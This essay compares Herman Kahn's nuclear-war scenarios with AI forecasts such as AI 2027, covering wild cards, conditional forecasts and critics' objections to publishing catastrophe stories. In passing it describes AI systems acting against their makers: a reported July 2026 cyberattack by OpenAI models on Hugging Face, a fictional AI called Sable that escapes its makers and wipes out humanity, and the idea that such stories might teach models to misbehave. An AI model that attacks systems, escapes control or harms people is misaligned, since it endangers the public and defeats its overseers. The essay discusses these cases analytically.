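The rise in women's employment was more a gradual trend than a wild card. The share of American women who had a job or were looking for one had already risen from about 34 per cent in 1950 to 41 per cent in 1967, and it reached 60 per cent by 2000. Kahn and Wiener's thirteen long-term trends include the shift towards service work, and their innovations include better birth control and automated housekeeping. Neither list includes women's move into paid work, although it would have been one of the easier trends to extend. Many of the events people call wild cards are gradual changes like this one.

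Kahn and Wiener, by contrast, named China's growth precisely as a possible surprise, then set it aside. *Appendix 2* (2015), a short guide to wild cards published by Cambridge University Press, gives China's change to a market economy as a typical wild card for anyone writing before 1979. Kahn and Wiener thought it unlikely, or at best an open question, that China would regain its old standing in the world. They placed it among the partially industrialised countries in 2000, with incomes of $200 to $600 a head. After two decades of very fast growth, the actual figure at market exchange rates was a little over $200 in 1965 dollars. The wild card had only just lifted China into the range they expected without it, and most of its effect on the rest of the world came after 2000.

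### How AI scenarios treat surprise

AI 2027 follows one main storyline that branches near the end, so it can include only surprises that fit that story. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their task is impossible, like predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, but still worth attempting. Their chapters on 2025 and 2026 do include politics. China's leader begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, and later that year 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

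The Centre for Future Generations could put different surprises in different scenarios. In "Plateau", AI progress stalls. In "Big AI", which Özcan and colleagues also describe, a series of deepfake crises pushes the United States towards restricting open models, and a few companies come to dominate. One ending, "Silicon Blackmail", covers what happens if even governments can no longer challenge those companies.

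Five developments of 2025 and 2026 show what a single story and a world with a stall each allowed for.

| What happened | AI 2027 (April 2025) | "Plateau" (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| In April 2025 the US raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent | Controls on chip exports, but no general trade war in 2025 or 2026 | A trade war makes American data centres more expensive |
| In February 2026 the US defence secretary declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" | In late 2026 the Pentagon quietly gives the leading company more work | No similar dispute |
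| In April 2026 Anthropic gave only about forty organisations access to a model that was very good at finding software flaws | The leading company keeps a dangerous model to itself in January 2027 | In late 2027 a company hesitates to publish a model that finds obscure flaws |
| AI progress sped up in 2026, at least on well-specified tasks | Progress speeds up | Progress has stalled by late 2026 |
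| AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026 | The stock market rises 30 per cent in 2026 | In one ending, AI shares collapse in 2027 |

"Plateau" includes the trade war partly because it was written later. AI 2027 came out one day after the American government announced sweeping tariffs, and the Centre published its scenarios three months after that. On the technology itself, AI 2027 has been much closer to events. But a set of scenarios doesn't fail because one turns out wrong, since most of them are expected to. "Plateau" kept the possibility of a stall under consideration, which would have been useful if one had come.

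The fall in AI shares is the most instructive of the five. In "Plateau" they collapse after a disappointing training run, but the real fall came while models were improving quickly. Reuters reported in November 2026 that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. By 4 December the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite was only about 4 per cent above where it started the year. A fall of this size isn't rare enough to be much of a wild card, but neither text combines fast technical progress with nervous investors.

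### When the radical technology is the main story

Kahn and Wiener assumed steady technological growth and treated a sudden jump as one possible surprise. In AI scenarios, the jump is the main story. Superintelligence would be a wild card to most of the public, but the leading AI companies are trying to build it, so it fits Hauptman and Steinmüller's description of a breakthrough that doesn't surprise the people who planned it.

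An author who has to explain a strange technology has little room for other surprises, and critics mostly argue about whether the technology will arrive on time. The surprises that authors leave out are therefore likely to be political, financial or institutional, such as an election, a credit squeeze, a lawsuit or a dispute between a company and its government. Lifland has acknowledged the pressure to leave such events out of AI 2027.

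These omissions matter because the technology depends on institutions. In AI 2027, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on computing alone, so it needs outside financing. If investors refused, the company would have to delay its next model, even if its researchers knew how to build it.

Suppose ten unrelated shocks of this kind are possible, and each has a 5 per cent chance a year of delaying the leading company by at least six months. Over the 33 months from the publication of AI 2027 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one delay would be 76 per cent. These figures are invented, and some shocks could speed the company up. A crisis over Taiwan, for instance, might cut off the supply of chips, or it might persuade the American government to pay for the computers itself. A delay would mainly affect the dates, which are the part of the story most readers remember.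 It wouldn't refute the idea that AI can accelerate its own development.

### Lists, warning signs and conditional forecasts

The simplest remedy is to publish a list of wild cards next to the main scenario. Readers can then see what the author considered and left out, and the story stays readable. But such lists are easy to extend and hard to use. According to Silva, Petersen's six categories of wild card range from geopolitical change to the "spiritual and paranormal". Researchers on the European Union's iKNOW project searched science fiction for ideas, and Hauptman and Steinmüller report that the wild cards found there were about as good as those from other sources.

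Listing a surprise may achieve little by itself. Kahn and Wiener listed fast growth in China, but none of their eight variations explored how it would affect the other major powers. A better use of a list is to add each event to the scenario and see which parts no longer hold. For example, an author could suppose that OpenBrain's lenders withdraw in January 2027 and work out whether the company could still automate coding by March. This takes a lot of effort, and twenty wild cards form 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations, so the author has to choose a few and may well choose the familiar ones.

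Early-warning signs are meant to give people time to react. The management scholar Igor Ansoff developed this idea in the 1970s under the name "weak signals", meaning early and incomplete hints of a change. *Wild cards, weak signals and organisational improvisation* (Mendonca, Cunha and colleagues, 2004) combines the search for such signals with an organisation's ability to improvise when a crisis arrives without warning. In AI, an early sign of something like "Plateau" would be that the length of tasks models can complete starts doubling more slowly, and an early sign of a funding shortage would be rising borrowing costs for data centres.

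A warning sign usually makes sense only to someone who already has a particular surprise in mind. Roberta Wohlstetter found that American officials had plenty of evidence before Pearl Harbor, but it was mixed in with many misleading and irrelevant reports and was much easier to pick out afterwards. Signs also produce false alarms. Suppose a wild card has a 5 per cent chance of happening, and its warning sign appears 80 per cent of the time when the event is coming and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't. When the sign appears, the chance of the event is still only about 17 per cent, so roughly five alarms in six are false. A company that cancelled a data centre at every alarm would usually waste money and would soon start ignoring the signs.

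There is little evidence about how well these methods work in practice. Silva found 71 articles on wild cards and related ideas, 65 per cent of them theoretical.

A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving by a certain date at 50 per cent if there is no financial crash and 20 per cent if there is one, and the chance of a crash at 10 per cent. The overall chance is then 47 per cent, only slightly below the estimate for no crash, but an official who reads the separate estimates can see how much to revise the schedule if markets collapse. An author can attach several such estimates to one scenario instead of writing a new scenario for each shock.

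Most conditional forecasts about wild cards will never be tested, because the conditions won't be met. If each condition has a 5 per cent chance, about nineteen in twenty forecasts will never be scored, and careless forecasters will look no worse than careful ones. Forecasters also have to define each condition precisely in advance, so that they can't add one later to excuse a missed date. More likely conditions, such as a fall in AI companies' spending on chips next year, would allow more forecasts to be scored, but they would no longer be wild cards.

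## Why detailed stories of catastrophe provoke attack

Someone who complains that a scenario leaves out a financial crash wants it to be more accurate, but many of Kahn's critics thought he should never have written *On Thermonuclear War*. The book sold about 30,000 copies and, as Wohlstetter puts it, caused a sensation. Kahn wrote in 1962 that some of the criticism dealt with strategy or research methods, but that much of it was about whether anyone should publish such a book at all, not whether he was correct.

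Critics have made much the same five charges against both Kahn and people who write about AI. Some of the charges are about a scenario's accuracy, and others are about the decision to publish it.

| Charge | Bears on accuracy? | Bears on publication? |
|---|---|---|
| It is indecent, or makes catastrophe seem normal | No | Yes |
| Its numbers are falsely precise | Yes | Only if the numbers mislead readers |
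| It helps bring about what it describes | Yes, because publishing it changes the odds | Yes |
| It serves the author's paymasters or career | Only where readers must take the author's word | Hardly |
| It is only fiction | Only if nothing outside the story supports it | No |

### Survivable or likely?

Kahn and the AI writers outraged people with nearly opposite claims. In one chapter, Kahn asked whether the survivors of a nuclear war would envy the dead, and answered that they would not. With enough preparation, he wrote, a war "would not preclude normal and happy lives for the majority of survivors". According to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher* (2005), this claim contributed most to his reputation. He also feared a cataclysm by 2000, but it did not make him notorious.

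Writers on AI anger people by saying that catastrophe is likely. A columnist in The Star called some of the AI 2027 team's views extreme, such as Kokotajlo's estimate of a 70 per cent chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity (*This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*, 2025). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went further in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

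Kahn's critics feared that he would make leaders less afraid of nuclear war and more willing to risk it, whereas many critics of people who write about AI fear that the public will become too afraid and that governments will then hold the technology back. In September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, President Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as "a HOAX". He also wrote that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026).

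Vitalik Buterin, a critic of AI 2027 who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, comes closest to Kahn's position in the argument about AI. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that the scenario's race ending gives extraordinary new powers to only one side. He thinks a biological attack would be far less certain to kill everyone if defenders had those powers too. Kahn similarly told people who took total destruction for granted that defences could change the number of dead.

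### Is it indecent to go into detail?

In a notorious 1961 review in *Scientific American*, James Newman, a mathematician and one of the magazine's editors, attacked Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* as "a moral tract on mass murder". He asked whether Kahn really existed, since nobody could think or write like this. The physicist Ralph Lapp, by contrast, classed Kahn among the supporters of disarmament. *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* (1963), published in Air & Space Forces Magazine, said Lapp was probably closer to the truth.

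The book contains passages that would upset almost anyone. Farsight describes Kahn's plan to label food by how radioactive it was after a war and give the contaminated food to the elderly. Radiation can take decades to cause cancer, so most old people would die of something else first. If there were not enough clean food for everyone, the plan would probably save lives. It is horrible to read about, but that isn't evidence that it would fail.

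Kahn replied to his critics mostly with analogies. He argued that forced prostitution had lasted longer in Victorian England than on the Continent partly because respectable people could not discuss it. He also said that nobody expects a surgical textbook to caption a picture "A particularly deplorable tumor". He answered the suspicion that anyone who studies war must like it by saying that a repressed sadist can still do useful work as a surgeon.

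Kahn conceded more in an October 1961 letter to a magazine whose reviewer, William Lee Miller, had called the book amoral. He agreed that a technical approach was not enough for moral questions, and that people should keep their revulsion against weapons of mass destruction. But he had written for professionals, who would have found his arguments less persuasive if he had kept stopping to express horror. He also thought awe was the worst possible state of mind for research.

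This defence works well for a specialist manual, but less well for a book that reached a wide public or a lecturer who boasted that he could be funny about nuclear war. Still, detail alone does not show that a writer is callous. Jonathan Schell, a leading opponent of nuclear weapons, wrote in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) that an account of their effects had to be "both technical and gruesome".

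A more serious version of the charge is that detail makes catastrophe seem normal. In 1965 a reviewer of *On Escalation* in The New York Review of Books decided that Kahn was no monster, but feared that he was making nuclear war seem ordinary, when for most people "its unthinkability is the only guarantee of its improbability". Kahn's answer was that nations would escalate their conflicts anyway, so they should understand the risks. The reviewer thought this "not such a bad one", but worried that the public had already lost its horror of the bomb, and asked who would be shocked if the president used small atomic weapons in Vietnam.

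No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. This is only weak evidence against the fear that familiarity would quickly wear away the taboo on using them, because nobody can tell how strong the taboo would have been without Kahn. Kahn himself wanted to strengthen it. He favoured an American pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, and opposed small battlefield nuclear weapons because they would blur the line between nuclear and ordinary war.

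Complaints about the decency of AI 2027 have mostly concerned readers' distress. Some people said it was harming readers' mental health. One of its authors asked for suggestions on how to help people react in a healthier way, and pointed out that the team had written a slowdown ending as well as the race ending.

Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, made a criticism closer to the one in *The New York Review of Books*. She thought the scenario made frightening outcomes look unavoidable and hid both its main assumptions and the points at which people could change course. She was partly right about the assumptions, since many of them are in notes and supplements that most readers will never open. The AI Futures Project has since answered her complaint about changing course with *Plan A*, which is about how people could do so.

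### Numbers for the dead

Kahn's habit of counting the dead became a joke. In early 1962, Dissent's *A Tract For Our Times* warned that the world was approaching a point where "not even Herman Kahn can find statistical consolation". The joke fits a table in *On Thermonuclear War*, "Tragic But Distinguishable Postwar States", which ranges from 2 million dead and a one-year economic recovery to 160 million dead and a recovery that takes a century.

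Kahn's figures rise in round steps, mostly by doubling, so a careful reader could tell that they were not measurements. He wanted to show that some nuclear wars would be far worse than others, because someone who thinks every nuclear war means the end of the world has no reason to plan for saving anyone.

Kahn (1984) gave a later version of the argument in *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues*. He supposed that defences and attacks on enemy weapons might cut deaths from 50–100 million to 10–40 million. Both estimates could be far off and the measures could still save tens of millions of people. But that might not hold if something else killed most of the survivors in either case. Kahn mentioned possible damage to the ozone layer and, less probably, a new ice age. In December 1983, five months after he died, a group of scientists published the first detailed calculations of a nuclear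 winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Researchers still disagree about how severe it would be.

Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi, Kahn's biographer, thought it was folly to downplay the scientific uncertainty about life after a nuclear war. The Washington Examiner calls this unfair, because Kahn openly discussed the "chilling uncertainties" and said that no policymaker could comfortably go to war on the basis of his speculations. But people are more likely to remember a table of deaths than the cautions around it.

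Kahn complained that critics seldom attacked the obvious weaknesses in his methods. When they objected to his cold rationality, he was tempted to ask whether they would prefer "a warm, human error". That is a fair reply to someone who dislikes numbers on principle, but it isn't evidence that a particular number is right.

Critics of AI 2027 have been more willing to check the arithmetic, which a vaguer scenario would not have allowed. Peter Johnson found that one of the models behind its dates assumed such rapidly accelerating growth that even an absurdly weak starting point would have led to human-level AI within a few years. In *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, Kokotajlo and colleagues admitted that they had built this part in a "quick-and-dirty way", but said they had relied more on a second model that was much less affected.

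### Did stories of surprise attack feed the arms race?

If publishing a scenario makes its events more likely, critics have a reason to oppose it even when the forecast is good. Kahn and his colleagues told stories about a surprise attack, and critics blamed such stories for feeding the arms race. But the stories would be self-fulfilling only if the arms race also made a surprise attack more likely.

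Some evidence supports the first step. In the 1950s Kahn advised the Gaither Committee, which warned President Eisenhower in 1957 that a Soviet surprise attack might soon be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground. The committee recommended many more missiles and a vast shelter programme. The United States later built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, although the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles in 1961. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary during the build-up, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

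Fear of a surprise attack cannot explain the whole build-up, though. The United States already had more than 18,000 nuclear warheads in 1960, over half the 1967 peak of 32,000 that Wohlstetter gives. Thousands of these were for battlefields, ships or air defence, and had little to do with surviving a first strike. The Soviet arsenal kept growing until 1986, when it reached 45,000. If the two sides had only been matching each other, they should have stopped expanding their arsenals at about the same time.

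Kahn argued that new weapons took ten to fifteen years to enter service, so neither side could design them in response to what the other was building. He had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and a general fear of the enemy can speed up a build-up even when neither side closely matches the other's weapons. Kahn also accepted that the weapons of the 1950s and early 1960s had created a very dangerous situation, in which an accidental war could easily have started.

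The scenarios also influenced which weapons the United States bought. They supported the case for missiles in silos and submarines, which an enemy could not easily destroy, and Kahn thought the move from bombers to missiles had made the world safer. But the scenarios also encouraged commanders to keep weapons ready to launch at short notice, which increased the risk of an accident. Overall, they could have made war either more or less likely.

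Kahn's books may have turned some readers against the arms race. Norman Podhoretz, the editor of *Commentary*, wrote that if he wanted to convince a sceptic that the balance of terror gave no security, he would recommend Kahn before any pacifist. Reason's *On Herman Kahn* (2005) quotes this remark but adds that the balance of terror did work in the end.

### Do stories of a race with China feed one?

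AI 2027 could fulfil itself more directly, because it predicts a race with China. An American official who reads about Chinese spies stealing Agent-2 may decide to move faster, and so may a Chinese official who reads about America's lead. Chinese news outlets, forums and video makers discussed the scenario.

In a footnote quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, *AI 2027* notes that some people mix prediction and recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and states, "We emphatically are not doing this". Its race ending also kills nearly everyone, so it does not make racing look attractive. But good intentions do not determine how readers react. Inference magazine's reviewer thought the scenario was "extremely unrealistic" about how great powers behave. He argued that real leaders would be terrified of upsetting nuclear deterrence, whereas the American leaders in the story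 are jubilant at the prospect of a decisive victory. If he is right, the scenario may lead each government to expect a more reckless rival than it has.

However, the race began before AI 2027 was published. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight in January 2025, three months before the scenario appeared. The Week's *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?* repeats the argument that if America ignores guardrails, China "will have no choice but to do the same", a mechanism that would operate without any scenario. There is no good evidence that AI 2027 made either government go faster.

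Trump's comments suggest a subtler danger, which is that authors cannot stop readers from accepting only half of a story. He accepts that America is in a race with China but rejects the warning that the race could end in catastrophe. He probably did not get either view from AI 2027, but a politician who likes the first half of such a story and not the second would naturally hold both.

A warning can be self-fulfilling because someone who hears that a technology could transform or destroy the world may well decide to build it first. The best evidence of this comes from much earlier warnings about AI. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but DeepMind's founders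 did meet Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute.

Another version of the charge applies only to AI. Language models learn from text, so stories about murderous machines might teach them to behave the same way. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* sets out this argument and rejects it. The concern is reasonable in principle, but AI companies choose their training data and can leave such stories out. It is therefore a better reason to filter the data than to ask people not to write them.

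### Warnings that work and then look wrong

Some disasters don't happen because people heed the warnings. Kahn feared that a cataclysm could come as early as 1965, but none came. By then the United States had put hundreds of missiles in protected silos, as he and others had urged. He may have helped prevent a war, or the danger may never have been as great as he thought.

When people act on a warning and no catastrophe follows, they learn little about whether the danger was real. Suppose a reader thinks a danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary, and that a real one has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if people ignore the warning and a 10 per cent chance if they act. If people act and nothing happens, the chance that the danger was real falls only from 50 to 47 per cent. If they ignore the warning and nothing happens, it falls to 33 per cent.

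Checking the reasons behind the warning is more useful, because evidence about them is available whether or not the catastrophe happens. For Kahn, this means asking whether an attacker could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. For AI 2027, it means asking whether AI speeds up AI research as much as the story requires, and whether capable systems develop goals their makers did not intend.

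Anyone who wrongly predicts a disaster can claim that the warning prevented it, so authors should say in advance which actions would prevent the disaster. Kahn could not credit shelters with keeping the peace, because the United States never built the large system he wanted. Likewise, if nobody takes the precautions that AI writers recommend and AI remains harmless, those writers should not claim to have prevented a catastrophe.

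### Who pays for the warnings?

Kahn worked at RAND when the Air Force was its main source of money, so it was easy to suspect that his war scenarios were meant to help sell bombers. But he sometimes argued against the Air Force's interests. He campaigned for fallout shelters even though, as Louis Menand observed in *The New Yorker* (quoted by Daily Kos), RAND was wary of civil defence because money for shelters meant less for the Air Force. He also told a group of Air Force officers that they had no war plans, only "wargasms". The Hudson Institute describes his main aim as convincing Americans that their existing doctrine was disastrous.

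These facts weaken the suspicion but don't remove it. Kahn also advised the federal civil defence office, which had good reason to like his enthusiasm for shelters. His idea of attacking military targets instead of cities required more and better weapons, which suited the Air Force. And shocking people made him famous, which must have helped him start his own institute.

The suspicions about AI writers contradict one another. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks blames a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and that he and his podcast co-hosts suggested the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop". They tied the warnings to the coming election and to competition from open-source AI. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He was attacking their business sense, but people who argue against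 their own interests usually deserve more trust. Regulation can also hurt small competitors more than large companies, so the leaders' likely motive depends on what the rules would require.

Other critics think the warnings help the AI companies by making their products sound immensely powerful. The science writer Adam Becker reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for *The Atlantic* under the headline "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". But Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere, which would cost the AI companies a lot of money.

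A defender of AI 2027 pointed out that Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety. When he left, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. That is strong evidence that he believes what he writes. The critic SE Gyges replied that someone can leave OpenAI over one serious disagreement and still share most of its assumptions. This seems to me the best form of the charge, because people who have spent years in the same companies and social circles can honestly make the same mistake.

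People who play down the danger can just as easily be suspected of self-interest. Jensen Huang, who agreed with Trump that there was too much alarm about AI, runs Nvidia, the company that sells most of the chips. Motives matter much more when readers have to rely on an author's judgement, as they do for Kokotajlo's 70 per cent, than when they can check a trend or calculation themselves.

### Only a story?

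Inference magazine's reviewer suggested reading AI 2027 as a forecast or as speculative fiction meant to convert readers to its authors' belief in a coming apocalypse, and recommended both. The scenario is fiction in that OpenBrain and its committee do not exist. Whether it is more than fiction depends on evidence outside the story, not on how much it sounds like a film.

"Hoax" is a stronger word, because it implies that the authors know the story is false. The team's bets make this hard to believe. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the team's standard for a superhuman coder by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet $800 against $100 that AI 2027 would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 story, which makes sense only for someone at least 89 per cent sure of winning. The team member who announced these bets thought they were "basically giving money away to Jan".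 So at least one person on the team admitted expecting the new scenario to do worse than the old one, which would be strange if the team were running a hoax.

Part of the fiction has also come true. In July 2026 OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Amodei cited it two months later when he called for a slowdown. The attack makes it much harder to dismiss AI systems that act against people's wishes as fantasy, but it gives far less support to the idea that they will destroy humanity.

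Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a story about an AI called Sable that escapes its makers and eventually wipes out humanity. They do not claim that events will follow this path. They think people can foresee the ending without foreseeing the route, just as a beginner can expect to lose to a chess champion without knowing the moves. This is a sound reply to attacks on the story's details, but the ending then rests entirely on the book's other arguments. Jacob Aron rejected those too in a *New Scientist* review headed "No, AI isn't going to kill us all". In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms of MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, praises AI 2027 for its emphasis on AI that improves itself. His agreement adds little independent support, because he starts from many of the same assumptions.

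The most famous attack on Kahn was itself a detailed story of catastrophe. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), an American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union without permission and sets off a Soviet doomsday machine that nobody can stop. Kubrick took the machine and some of the dialogue from *On Thermonuclear War*. He also mocked Kahn's optimism about survival. Kahn had proposed that New Yorkers could shelter in caverns, and Strangelove plans to repopulate the country from underground with ten women for every man. According to the Washington Examiner's *Thinking Big* (2009), that scene led film historians to link the character to Kahn.

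Kubrick and Kahn had met and got on well, though Farsight concludes that Kubrick was not a fan. Ghamari-Tabrizi argues that both used sick humour to get people to talk about the bomb. Kahn enjoyed the film and jokingly asked whether he was owed a royalty. He had invented the doomsday machine to embarrass people who believed in massive retaliation, since it was the ideal weapon for their policy. In the film, Strangelove has already rejected such a machine after a study by the "BLAND Corporation", and he is appalled that the Soviets kept theirs secret. Even audiences who did not believe that any of this would happen could see that a deterrent does not work if it is kept secret.
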